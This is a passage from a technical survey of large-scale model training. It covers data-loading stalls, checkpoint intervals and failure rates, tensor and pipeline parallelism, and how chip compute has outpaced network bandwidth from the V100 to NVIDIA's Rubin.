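|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 115 KB (one image) | 24 billion | 200,000 | 330 MB/s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 bytes (one token) | 19 billion | 5 billion | 28 KB/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 bytes (one token) | 2,400 billion | 600 billion | 0.7 KB/s |

One image and one token take about the same amount of arithmetic in the first two models, but the image is nearly 30,000 times as large. Larger language models need even less data per second, because the arithmetic per token grows with the number of weights while the token stays the same size. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 405B used about 11 MB of text per second in total, less than the 15–50 MB/s that a single hard disk could read in Mohan and colleagues' tests.

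### The same measurements on an H100

Most studies of data stalls used image models on chips about a tenth as fast as today's. Andersen and colleagues repeated this kind of study on an H100 with 11 models for text, photos, medical scans and speech. They first switched off all overlap, so each batch finished every stage before the next one started. Reading from storage took at most 7% of the time for any model. Computation took 96–98% of the time for the four language models. For photos, decoding took about 35% and other preparation 42–45%. For 3D-UNet, a small model trained on compressed brain scans, decoding took 83%.

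These percentages measure how much work each stage involves, not how long the chip waits in normal use. With eight processes loading data in parallel, ResNet-50 reached full speed and the chip was busy about 90% of the time. Even with 16 processes, 3D-UNet could not get data fast enough, and the chip was busy only 5–8% of the time.

File format affects speed only when data preparation is the bottleneck. Storing photos as PNG instead of JPEG nearly halved ResNet-50's speed, from 2,876 to 1,547 images per second, because PNG files take much longer to decode. For text and speech, the format changed the speed by less than 1%.

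The loading software also didn't start preparing the next pass through the data until the current one had ended. As a result, training sat idle between passes for 65 seconds with 3D-UNet, almost 6 seconds with ResNet-50, and only 0.03 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Storage stopped being a bottleneck for images partly because drives improved. Andersen and colleagues' drive reads at 6.7 GB/s, nearly 13 times as fast as Mohan and colleagues' drive. Eight H100s training ResNet-50 at the measured speed would need about 2.6 GB/s, which only the newer drive could supply. But the image tests used one chip with its own local drive, and Yang and Cong's limit still applies when hundreds of machines share a storage system.

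The result for text is more certain. Andersen and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on faster H100s, where one chip needed just under 50 KB/s and eight needed about 370 KB/s. Larger clusters are unlikely to close a gap of four orders of magnitude, at least once training is under way.

### Images, video and sound alongside text

Preparing data became time-consuming again when developers began to train language models on more than text. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a loading system at ByteDance, reports that producing one token from audio takes about 300 times as much preparation as producing one from text, and about four times as much as producing one from an image. Developers usually decode the data during training because storing it decoded can take up to 200 times as much space.

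Samples also differ greatly, and one chip may get a short clip while another gets a long, high-resolution video. Training can continue only when every chip has finished, so all of them wait for the slowest preparation. *DATAHELIX* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one step in training a model on video and text in which one chip waited 61 seconds for its data and another spent 60 seconds waiting for the other chips. A profile of the second chip alone would suggest a slow network, although the delay began with a video that was slow to prepare.

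Li and colleagues' system, DataHelix, estimates how long each sample will take to prepare and decides where it can be ready in time. It does this before decoding, when the sample is still a short description that takes almost no time to send. Across 11 combinations of model and data, training on eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips was on average 2.7 times as fast with DataHelix as with standard loaders. The share of steps in which data arrived late fell from 51% to 16%.

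Part of that gain came from using more processors. DataHelix was 1.8 times as fast as a general-purpose system with the same 96 processor cores. On four machines with two A100s each, it was only 1.36 times as fast as standard loaders. Increasing the number of remote loading servers from 16 to 24 often slowed training because the servers competed for the network.

Zhao and colleagues report a larger gain, of up to 4.5 times. In their main comparisons, the standard loaders already prepared each batch in time, but some chips received far more arithmetic than others. The arithmetic for attention grows with the square of a text's length, so two texts of 30 and 70 tokens need 16% more of it than two of 50. In one test with real data, the heaviest portion of a batch took 6.9 times as much arithmetic as the lightest. ByteDance's loader spreads the work more evenly before the data reach the chips,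 which in one case cut the time per step from 37 to 16 seconds.

Model size probably explains why DataHelix removed real data stalls and MegaScale-Data mostly did not. Li and colleagues used DataHelix to train models of up to about 3 billion parameters, which leave little time to prepare data. Zhao and colleagues' main example for MegaScale-Data combined a 12-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter image model, and one step took about 14 seconds. Larger models do more arithmetic per image, clip or token of text, so they should stall less on the same data, but the work must still be divided evenly.

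ByteDance's standard loaders also ran short of memory. A training run may draw on hundreds of datasets, and each loading process keeps its own connection, index and buffer for each of them. These copies took up more than 70% of the loaders' memory. MegaScale-Data gives each dataset its own loader and shares the output, which reduced memory use by a factor of up to 13.5.

### Failures and the cost of saving

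Checkpointing is the part of input/output that grows with the size of the cluster. In ordinary synchronous training, all chips must finish a step together, so when one fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from the last checkpoint. According to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), if each chip fails on average every m hours and failures are independent, a cluster of N chips has a failure every m/N hours on average.

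*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average interval of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 of Meta's chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives 56 hours for a run on 480 B200s, NVIDIA's successor to the H100. That paper is an operational record by Lablup, the South Korean company whose software managed the cluster.

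| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Implied time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 years |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | 3.1 years |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |

The implied time per chip varies by a factor of six between rows, although it would be the same in every row if only the number of chips mattered. The hardware differed, and the three sources may not count interruptions in the same way. Dividing by N is therefore a reasonable way to predict how often a larger cluster of the same equipment would be interrupted, but not to compare different clusters. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

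Saving often costs time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save stops training for C seconds, the interval between saves is T, and failures come every M seconds on average. Saving then takes a fraction C/T of the time. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 seconds of work, which is a fraction T/2M. The total is

$$\text{fraction lost} = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

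This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the rule that John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined:

$$T_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad \text{smallest fraction lost} = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{M}}$$

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive a version of the formula for the best checkpoint interval that includes recovery time. Including recovery time makes little difference when saves are short and failures are rare. For Llama 3, with a 30-second pause for each save and a 10-minute recovery after each failure, it raises the best interval from 13.6 to 14.5 minutes.

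The next table applies Young's rule to Llama 3's unexpected interruptions and to 100,000 chips that fail at the same rate.

| Pause per save | Best interval, 16,384 chips | Time lost | Best interval, 100,000 chips | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% | 2.3 minutes | 7% |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 7% | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% | 11 minutes | 36% |

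(The rule assumes that pauses are short compared with the time between failures, so the last figure is rough.)

Restarting also takes time. Restarts of 10 minutes each would add about 5% to training time on 16,384 chips and 33% on 100,000. The time lost to restarts grows in proportion to the number of chips, while the time lost to saving and repeated work grows only with the square root of that number. Very large clusters therefore gain more from faster restarts than from faster saves. Restarts may also slow down as clusters grow. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds.

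Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time during Llama 3's training went to useful work. Lost time from all causes therefore averaged less than 19 minutes per unexpected interruption. If a restart took 10 minutes, Young's rule implies that each save paused training for at most about 12 seconds.

### Saving in the background

A synchronous save stops training until the checkpoint is in storage. An asynchronous save stops it only while the chips copy their data to the server's ordinary memory. The server then writes the data to storage while training continues.

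Andersen and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous saving with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose checkpoint takes up 19 GB. A synchronous save to a local drive stopped training for 28.6 seconds, and an asynchronous save stopped it for 8.4 seconds. When they saved every 100 steps, training ran at 70% of its normal speed with synchronous saving and 89% with asynchronous saving. When they saved every 10 steps, it ran at only 19% and 23%, because the drive had not finished writing one checkpoint when the next was due.

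Those losses are high because the model was saved every 100 steps, which take a little over a minute. At Llama 3's failure rate, a single chip would fail once in almost six years, and Young's rule would give a synchronous save about once a day. Even with 1,000 steps between saves, the loss was under 5% for synchronous saving and at most 1.3% for asynchronous saving.

On a large cluster, which must save often, cutting the pause from 28.6 to 8.4 seconds would reduce the smallest possible loss of time by almost half. The actual times would differ, because each chip saves only its part of the model and thousands of chips may write to the same storage system.

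Background saving can also slow training. In a test reported in *FFTrainer*, it made each step seven times as long, because the copying competed with training for the link between the chips and the server's memory. *GoCkpt* (2025) proposes spreading the copying over several steps, so that less of it delays computation.

### What 504 chips lost in practice

Lablup's record covers 55 days in late 2025, when the Korean company Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 63 servers with eight B200 GPUs each. Training used 60 servers, and the other three were spares. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model would be about 5 TB.

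Reading text did not slow training once it was under way. Each server loaded its data into memory at the start. Traffic from storage then fell almost to zero, and the chips were busy more than 99% of the time.

At startup, loading the data initially took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. The training software was supposed to read large files from end to end, but 60 servers sent the storage system many small, scattered requests at once. The part of the system that tracks where files are could not keep up. Engineers split the files so that each process read its own and changed some storage settings, which cut the loading time to less than eight minutes.

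For most of the run, the cluster saved the model every 134 minutes. Lablup estimates that each save paused training for about 18 seconds, which makes the best interval 45 minutes. By Young's formula, the longer interval raised the loss of training time only from 1.3% to 2.2%. The pause length is a rough estimate because the monitoring system took a reading only every 30 seconds.

Over the whole period, 23 runs ended abnormally and lost 22.6 hours of work, an average of just under an hour each. Loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes, but the full interruption lasted a median of 3.3 hours when people restarted the job and 1.9 hours when software did. Only four of the 21 recoveries were automatic, so this difference is uncertain. Some manual restarts took far longer because nobody was there to respond to failures at night or at weekends.

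A faster storage network would probably not have helped much. Loading used on average 22% of the storage system's maximum read speed, and saving used 16% of its maximum write speed. During saves, requests spent 93% of their time queuing because most servers wrote at the same time.

*TierCheck* (2026) describes a system designed to shorten recovery by storing small, frequent records of what has changed since the last full checkpoint. After a software failure in a 20-billion-parameter model, the system took 4.5 seconds to load the saved state and 4.3 seconds to repeat the lost steps. Such a system would remove most of the repeated work in a run like Upstage's, but not the hours spent finding a fault or waiting for a replacement server.

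Some servers slowed down without failing, which is harder to detect than a failure because a slow server may not report an error. The other servers have to wait for it at each step. Upstage's cluster did not record the speed of individual steps, so operators noticed slow servers only by comparing runs. They then gave the suspected servers small jobs to keep them out of training. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

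## Splitting language models across chips, 2019–2023

Compressing gradients and enlarging batches only help if every chip can hold the whole model, and language models soon became too large for that. BERT had 0.34 billion parameters in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 2.8 TB. The A100, the successor to the V100, has up to 80 GB of memory, so holding all of this takes at least 35 of them.

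The intermediate results of the forward pass also take up memory, because the backward pass uses them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for their size in a Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all large language models. For a single text of 2,048 tokens, the results for GPT-3 come to 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB for all 96 layers. Chips can discard most of these results and recalculate them later, but in NVIDIA's training runs that made each step take 30–40% longer.

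Sharded data parallelism solves the problem of storing the weights, but each chip still has to receive every layer's weights in each pass, however few tokens it processes. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) compared sharding with dividing the model itself. They trained a model of GPT-3's size on a fixed batch of 1,536 texts. On 384 A100s, sharding alone reached 144 TFLOP/s per chip and dividing the model reached 153. On 1,536 chips, with one text per chip, sharding fell to 44 TFLOP/s per chip, while dividing the model reached 141.

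### Cutting a layer into pieces

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) described the form of tensor parallelism that most later systems adopted. A Transformer layer has an attention block, which compares tokens with one another, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each token enters and leaves each block as a list of h numbers, where h is the width of the model.

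The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. A expands each token from h numbers to 4h, and B reduces it to h again. On two chips, Shoeybi and colleagues cut A into a left half and a right half, and B into a top half and a bottom half:

$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each chip can calculate one of the two terms without data from the other chip. Each term is the same size as the full output but is only part of the sum, so the chips need an all-reduce to add them.

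If the chips cut A into top and bottom halves instead, they would need another exchange in the middle of the block, because each would have only a partial sum and f must be applied to the full sum. This function roughly keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If one chip had 3 and the other had −2, the correct result would be about 1, but applying f separately and then adding would give about 3.

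Attention is easier to split because it consists of many separate comparisons, called heads. Each chip handles some of the heads, along with the matching columns of the three matrices that prepare their inputs. The block's output matrix is split by rows, like B, and a second all-reduce adds the results. The backward pass needs two more all-reduces, for a total of four per layer, because each chip can calculate only part of the gradient for each block's input.

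The exchanges in tensor parallelism are hard to overlap with arithmetic because the next block can't start without the complete sum. Gradient exchanges are easier to overlap because the summed gradients aren't used until the optimizer runs at the end of the step. Tensor parallelism also repeats its exchanges for every portion of the batch, while gradients need only one exchange per step.

The amount of arithmetic per byte sent follows from the sizes of the matrices. A layer has about 12h² weights, which take 72h² FLOP per token in a full training step. If t chips share the layer, each does 72h²/t. In each of the four all-reduces, a chip sends 2(t−1)/t times h numbers per token, at 2 bytes each. So

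$$\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{bytes sent}} = \frac{72h^2/t}{16h(t-1)/t} = \frac{4.5\,h}{t-1}$$

Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta split each layer over 8 chips, so each chip does about 10,500 FLOP for every byte it sends. At peak speed, an H100 can do about 2,200 FLOP in the time it takes to send one byte within a server. Communication therefore takes about 21% as long as the arithmetic at peak speed, or 8% at the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta averaged. Over a single scale-out link, it would take 1.9 times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed, or 0.76 times as long at Meta's average.

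Shoeybi and colleagues had every chip run the same small operations in full, which avoided further exchanges but stored the same intermediate results on every chip. Korthikanti and colleagues split these operations across chips by token. Their method runs the small operations midway through the all-reduce, when each chip holds only its part of the finished sum, so it saves memory without sending more data.

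### Fewer copies of the model

With pure data parallelism on Llama 3's 16,384 chips, exchanging gradients over one 50 GB/s link per chip would take about five times as long as the arithmetic. Splitting each copy of the model across 8 chips cuts the weights on each chip, and therefore the gradients it exchanges, to an eighth, but each chip does the same amount of arithmetic. The formula for data parallelism still works if B is the number of tokens per copy of the model.

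| Chips per copy | Copies | Tokens per copy and step | Gradient exchange ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 5.2 |
| 8 (tensor parallelism) | 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.65 |
| 128 (8-way tensor, 16-stage pipeline) | 128 | 131,072 | 0.04 |

Tensor parallelism within a server lowers the figure from 5.2 to 0.65 but adds communication inside every layer. Pure data parallelism also reaches 0.65 if the chips in each server sum their gradients first, because both methods then send one model's gradient out of each server over eight links. Compared with data parallelism organized this way, tensor parallelism therefore saves memory but does not reduce traffic between servers.

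Meta used the arrangement in the last row. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it summed gradients as 32-bit numbers. This raises the ratio from 0.04 to about 0.06, but the communication is still small enough to overlap with the backward pass.

### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism sends far less data than tensor parallelism. In Llama 3, a chip passes at most 33 KB per token to the next stage and the same amount back in the backward pass. For tensor parallelism, the same chip sends about 1.8 MB per token for its roughly eight layers. The main drawback of a pipeline is idle time.

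If the whole batch went through the p stages as a single unit, only one stage would work at a time and the chips would be idle for a fraction 1−1/p of the time. Software therefore splits the batch into m micro-batches that follow one another through the stages. The table shows the forward pass for three stages and four micro-batches.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
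| Stage 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | idle | idle |
| Stage 2 | idle | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | idle |
| Stage 3 | idle | idle | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |

Each stage works for m periods, but the last one starts p−1 periods late, so the pass takes m+p−1 periods. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. The idle fraction is

$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

which is 2/6, or a third, in the table. With 4 stages, it is 27% for 8 micro-batches and 9% for 32.

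Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) introduced this schedule at Google in *GPipe* and described the idle time as almost negligible when there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. However, the formula gives an idle time of 18% for 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, and their measurements support it. With 32 micro-batches, a Transformer ran 3.5 times as fast on 8 chips as on 2, close to the predicted 3.4.

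More micro-batches mean less idle time, but the simple schedule stores intermediate results for all of them until the backward pass begins. Later schedules alternate forward and backward passes, so that no stage stores results for more micro-batches than there are stages. Narayanan and colleagues also reduced the idle time by giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group. Each micro-batch then passes through every chip several times, and the chips start work sooner. With v groups per chip, the idle time falls by a factor of v and the traffic between stages rises by the same factor. On a model of GPT-3's size, this arrangement raised training speed by up to about 10%.

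When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, each copy of the model was split into 16 stages and processed only 16 texts per step. With one text per micro-batch, the simple schedule would have left the chips idle for 15/31, or 48%, of the time. Meta instead assigned several groups of layers to each chip. With eight groups of one layer each, the idle time would be about 10%. On 8,192 chips, each copy processed 32 texts per step, and the idle time would be about 6%. That difference alone would slow each chip by about 5% when the cluster doubled. Measured throughput per chip fell by 7%, from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch per copy.

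### Megatron-LM's results

Shoeybi and colleagues began with a 1.2-billion-parameter model on one V100, which ran at 39 TFLOP/s, or 30% of the chip's peak. They then made the model larger as they added chips. When they split an 8.3-billion-parameter model over 8 chips, each chip ran at 77% of the single chip's speed. With 64 such copies on 512 chips, each chip ran at about 75%. Splitting the model caused nearly all of the loss, and exchanging gradients among the 64 copies added only two or three percentage points.

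The result depended on the model growing with the number of chips. Splitting the 1.2-billion-parameter model over 8 chips without changing the batch made training only 2.98 times as fast as on one. Narrower pieces involve less arithmetic for each byte exchanged, and a chip multiplies them less efficiently.

Two years later, Narayanan and colleagues combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on up to 3,072 A100s.

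| Parameters | Width | Split within layers × stages | Chips | Share of peak speed | Without repeated forward pass (MFU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2,304 | 1 × 1 | 32 | 44% | 33% |
| 18 billion | 6,144 | 8 × 1 | 256 | 43% | 32% |
| 146 billion | 12,288 | 8 × 8 | 1,536 | 47% | 36% |
| 530 billion | 20,480 | 8 × 35 | 2,520 | 52% | 39% |
| 1 trillion | 25,600 | 8 × 64 | 3,072 | 52% | 39% |

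Speed per chip rose as the models grew, because larger matrices make better use of the arithmetic units and communication did not grow much relative to arithmetic. This was good evidence at the time that computation could remain the largest part of training time on thousands of chips. But the batch also grew, from 512 texts to 3,072, which helped to reduce the share of time lost to exchanging gradients and to keep the pipelines full.

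Narayanan and colleagues' chips repeated the forward pass to save memory, and the published 52% includes the repeated pass, so it isn't comparable with Llama 3's 41%. The last column excludes the repeated work by taking three quarters of the published share. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM has two published figures for the same reason, 57.8% with repeated work and 46.2% without, which Janapa Reddi cites.

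Much of the later improvement came from recalculating less of the forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues saved enough memory that they needed to recalculate only a small part of it, and they chose results that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recalculate. This raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s from 42.1% to 54.2%.

Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed. They recommended splitting layers over all the chips in a server before adding pipeline stages, but that isn't always best. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s reached an MFU of 62% with four pipeline stages and no splitting within layers, but only 47–52% with each layer split over four chips and no pipeline.

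### A forecast that communication would take half the time

Pati, Aga and colleagues, at the chip maker AMD and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Computation vs. Communication Scaling for Future Transformers on Future Hardware* (2023) that this could not last. They later published a revised version as *Tale of Two Cs*.

They separated communication that holds up arithmetic, which they called serialized, from communication that can overlap with it. Tensor parallelism causes the first kind and data parallelism the second. For a model of width H, texts of length SL, a batch of B texts and layers split over TP chips, they worked out how arithmetic and communication grow:

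| | Arithmetic per chip grows with | Bytes grow with | Arithmetic per byte grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialized (tensor parallelism) | H · SL · B · (H + SL) / TP | H · SL · B | (H + SL) / TP |
| Overlapped (data parallelism) | H² · SL · B / TP | H² / TP | SL · B |

Wider models and longer texts therefore increase the share of time spent on arithmetic, while splitting layers over more chips increases the share spent on communication. In practice, width matters far more than text length. In Narayanan and colleagues' exact count of operations, text length (SL) has only a sixth of the weight of width (H), so at a width of 64K (about 65,000), texts of 4,096 tokens add about 1% to the arithmetic.

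Pati and colleagues argued that layers would have to be split over more chips because models had grown about 1,000 times larger while memory per chip had grown only fivefold. They assumed that a 3.9-billion-parameter model from 2019 needed 8 chips, scaled that number up with model size and down with memory per chip, and concluded that the largest models of 2022 would need layers split over roughly 250 to 550 chips. They also expected the shortage of memory to shrink batches to a single text per copy of the model. Communication takes a growing share of the time if the number of chips per layer grows faster than the sum of the hidden size (the width of the model's layers) and the sequence length.

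No such system existed, so they projected its speed from measurements on existing hardware. They ran BERT on one AMD MI210 and timed each type of operation. They then scaled the time of a matrix multiplication in proportion to text length and to the square of the model's width, and scaled the other operations in a similar way. They timed all-reduces across four MI210s in one server and scaled those times with the volume of data. The projections differed from measured times for individual operations by about 15% for matrix multiplications and 11% for all-reduces. This method let them estimate the speed of 198 configurations in about a two-thousandth of the computing time needed to run them.

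They needed no projection for gradient exchanges because they ran the relevant multiplications and all-reduces at full size, one after the other, and compared the times.

The study paired a width of 4K with a 16-way split and a width of 16K with a 64-way split. At the same ratio, a width of 64K, which the study associated with a model of 10 trillion parameters, needs a 256-way split. As the width and the split increased together, serialized communication rose from about 20% of training time to about 50%. The study repeated the estimate for chips that had become two or four times faster relative to the network. The last column below is for 4,096 tokens per copy and a 16-way split.

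| Chip speed relative to network | Serialized communication, share of time | Overlapped communication, relative to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 20–50% | 20–55% |
| 2 times | 30–65% | 50–100% |
| 4 times | 40–75% | 80–210% |

Above 100%, some of the gradient exchange is exposed even with perfect overlap.

Pati and colleagues also worked through a future case in which a model with a width of 64K is split 128 ways, each copy of the model processes one text of 4,096 tokens, and chips are four times faster relative to the network. Serialized communication took 47% of the time and arithmetic 53%. The gradient exchange took 9%, but it ran entirely during the arithmetic and so did not lengthen the step. This assumed that gradients travel at the speed of links inside a server. They cite a slowdown of about eight times for slower links and for interference between communication and arithmetic,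 which would make the exchange take longer than all the arithmetic.

The 47% is hard to reconcile with the earlier 50%. Going from a 256-way to a 128-way split should halve the ratio of communication time to arithmetic time, and chips four times as fast should quadruple it, so communication's share should rise from 50% to about two thirds. The projections are probably more reliable for the direction of change than for exact percentages.

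### How well the assumptions hold

The forecast depends mostly on how many chips each layer is split over. Narayanan and colleagues had already trained a 530-billion-parameter model with each copy spread over 280 chips, which is within Pati and colleagues' range of 250 to 550. But they split each layer over only 8 chips and divided the layers into 35 pipeline stages. Meta later did the same with Llama 3, splitting layers of width 16K over 8 chips instead of the 64 in the forecast.

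Splitting a model across fewer chips greatly reduces the share of time spent on communication. By the formula for arithmetic per byte, an 8-way split does 36 times as much arithmetic per byte as a 256-way split, so communication that takes 50% of the time in the 256-way split would take about 3% in the 8-way split. In the future case with faster chips, going from a 128-way split to an 8-way split would reduce communication's share from 47% to about 5%.

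Pati and colleagues note that pipelines could limit how much layers are split. They left pipelines out because a pipeline either wastes time or needs many micro-batches, which they said would use more memory and could make the model worse. The wasted time was modest in practice. In the 530-billion-parameter run, each copy of the model processed 280 texts per step. With one text per micro-batch, 35 stages would be idle for 11% of the time even under the simple schedule.

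The forecast was too optimistic in another respect. Its all-reduce times came from four chips in one server, and no server of that period held 256 chips. A real 256-way split would have used slower links and spent well over half its time on communication, which is a good reason engineers avoided it.

Batch size doesn't affect the 50% figure, because B cancels out of the ratio for tensor parallelism, but it does matter for gradient exchanges. Pati and colleagues took a batch of one text per copy as typical of large models. One text is a normal size for a micro-batch, but the copies exchange gradients only after the last micro-batch of a step. Each copy of Llama 3 processed 131,072 tokens between exchanges, 32 times the 4,096 in the future case. With that many tokens, the overlapped exchange would shrink from 9% of the time to about 0.3%, and it would still be easy to overlap with computation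 even after an eightfold slowdown.

Tensor-parallel communication can also overlap with computation, because chips can start sending the finished parts of a result while they calculate the rest. *T3* (2024), which proposes hardware to do this automatically, estimates an average speedup of 30% for the communication-heavy parts of a Transformer. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes training on more than 10,000 chips, reports that overlapping all three kinds of communication in software raised MFU by 6.2 percentage points.

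The forecast took its hardware trend from a single generation of chips. Pati and colleagues put the growth in arithmetic speed between 2018 and 2020 at about 5 times for NVIDIA and 7 times for AMD, while network bandwidth roughly doubled. The NVIDIA figure is too high for ordinary training. The V100's peak is 130 TFLOP/s, calculated from Shoeybi and colleagues' numbers, and the A100's is 312, or 2.4 times as high. The fivefold figure probably uses NVIDIA's higher rating for matrices in which half the entries are zero. On the ordinary ratings, the ratio of arithmetic speed to network bandwidth rose only about 20% from the V100 to the A100, far less than the factor of two to four in the forecast.

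## Faster chips on slower-growing networks, 2020–2026

The gap between arithmetic speed and network speed opened mainly with the H100. The H100 does 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the A100, but its links to chips in the same server are only 1.5 times as fast, and its links to other servers are twice as fast.

### Five generations of NVIDIA chips

The table gives the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, not the higher rating for matrices that are half zeros. Bandwidths are in GB/s per chip in one direction, with the FLOP per byte in brackets. Fernandez and colleagues collected NVIDIA's figures for the first three chips. The arithmetic and memory figures for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, follow from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a comparison by the vendor CUDO Compute. Its scale-up figure is from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under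 Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). The figures for Rubin, the newest generation in full production, are NVIDIA's own.

| Chip | TFLOP/s | Memory | Scale-up | Scale-out | Chips on one scale-up network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 900 (140) | 150 (830) | 12.5 (10,000) | 8 |
| A100 | 312 | 2,000 (160) | 300 (1,000) | 25 (12,500) | 8 |
| H100 | 990 | 3,350 (300) | 450 (2,200) | 50 (20,000) | 8 |
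| Blackwell | 2,500 | 8,000 (310) | 900 (2,800) | varies by system | up to 72 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19,200 (210) | 1,500 (2,700) | 225 (18,000) | up to 72 |

From the A100 to the H100, the ratio of compute to bandwidth roughly doubled for memory and for the scale-up network, and rose by 60% for the scale-out network. Since then it has changed much less at 16-bit precision. Rubin's ratio is about a third lower than the H100's for memory and slightly lower for the scale-out network. Pati and colleagues assumed in their forecast that chips would become two to four times faster relative to the network. The scale-up ratio rose within that range, by a factor of 2.6 from the A100 to Rubin.

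Scale-out bandwidth depends on the system as well as the chip. The figure of 225 GB/s per chip applies to a rack of 72 Rubins. For a server with four Rubins, NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet assumes 100 GB/s per chip, which doubles the ratio to 40,000.

Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that NVIDIA had lowered Rubin's memory and scale-up bandwidth targets from those in that data sheet. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth fell by 12.7% and scale-up bandwidth by 16.7%, while arithmetic speed stayed the same and the rack's scale-out bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. Under the old targets, Rubin's scale-up ratio would have been about 2,200, the same as the H100's.

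The number of chips on the fast network changed more than the ratios did. If 16 chips share each layer of a model as wide as Llama 3 405B, each chip does about 4,900 FLOP for every byte it sends, according to the formula for tensor parallelism. Sixteen H100s don't fit in one server, and the exchange would take four times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed if it ran over one scale-out link per chip. In a Rubin rack, all 16 chips are on the scale-up network, and the exchange would take about half as long as the arithmetic.

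The rack helps less with gradients. Its 72 chips can together send 16 TB/s to other racks, so when they sum their gradients before sending them on, each chip's scale-up link is the bottleneck. To hide that exchange behind the backward pass, each chip must process about 2,700 tokens when running at peak speed, slightly more than the 2,475 for an H100.

### Smaller numbers widen the gap again

Rubin's speedup over Blackwell depends on the number format. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a comparison from January 2026, gives a range of 1.6 to 5 times, with 1.6 for 16-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 3.5 times for training with 4-bit numbers.

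| Format | Blackwell, TFLOP/s | Rubin, TFLOP/s | Blackwell, FLOP per scale-up byte | Rubin, FLOP per scale-up byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,700 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 17,500 | 5,600 | 11,700 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 35,000 | 11,100 | 23,300 |

Numbers with fewer bits also take less time to send. If chips exchange 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, each exchange takes half as long, which on Blackwell exactly offsets the doubled arithmetic speed. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits makes arithmetic 4.4 times as fast, so communication time would still more than double relative to arithmetic time. Training doesn't always get this saving, because chips may exchange results with more bits than they use for arithmetic, as Meta's did with Llama 3's gradients.

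### Twice the speed from three times the arithmetic

Fernandez and colleagues ran the same training job on A100s and H100s, using the best combination of parallelism methods for each. MFU was 59.67% on the A100s and 40.77% on the H100s. Multiplying by each chip's peak speed gives 186 and 404 TFLOP/s, so the H100 was 2.2 times as fast in practice, though its peak speed is 3.2 times as high.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the lower MFU to exposed communication, which they say rose by 12.83%. That is probably only part of the explanation, because even if the chips spent another 13% of the whole step waiting, an MFU of 60% would fall only to about 50%. Memory bandwidth probably accounts for some of the rest. It grew by a factor of only 1.7 between the two chips, and faster arithmetic units do not speed up operations limited by memory.

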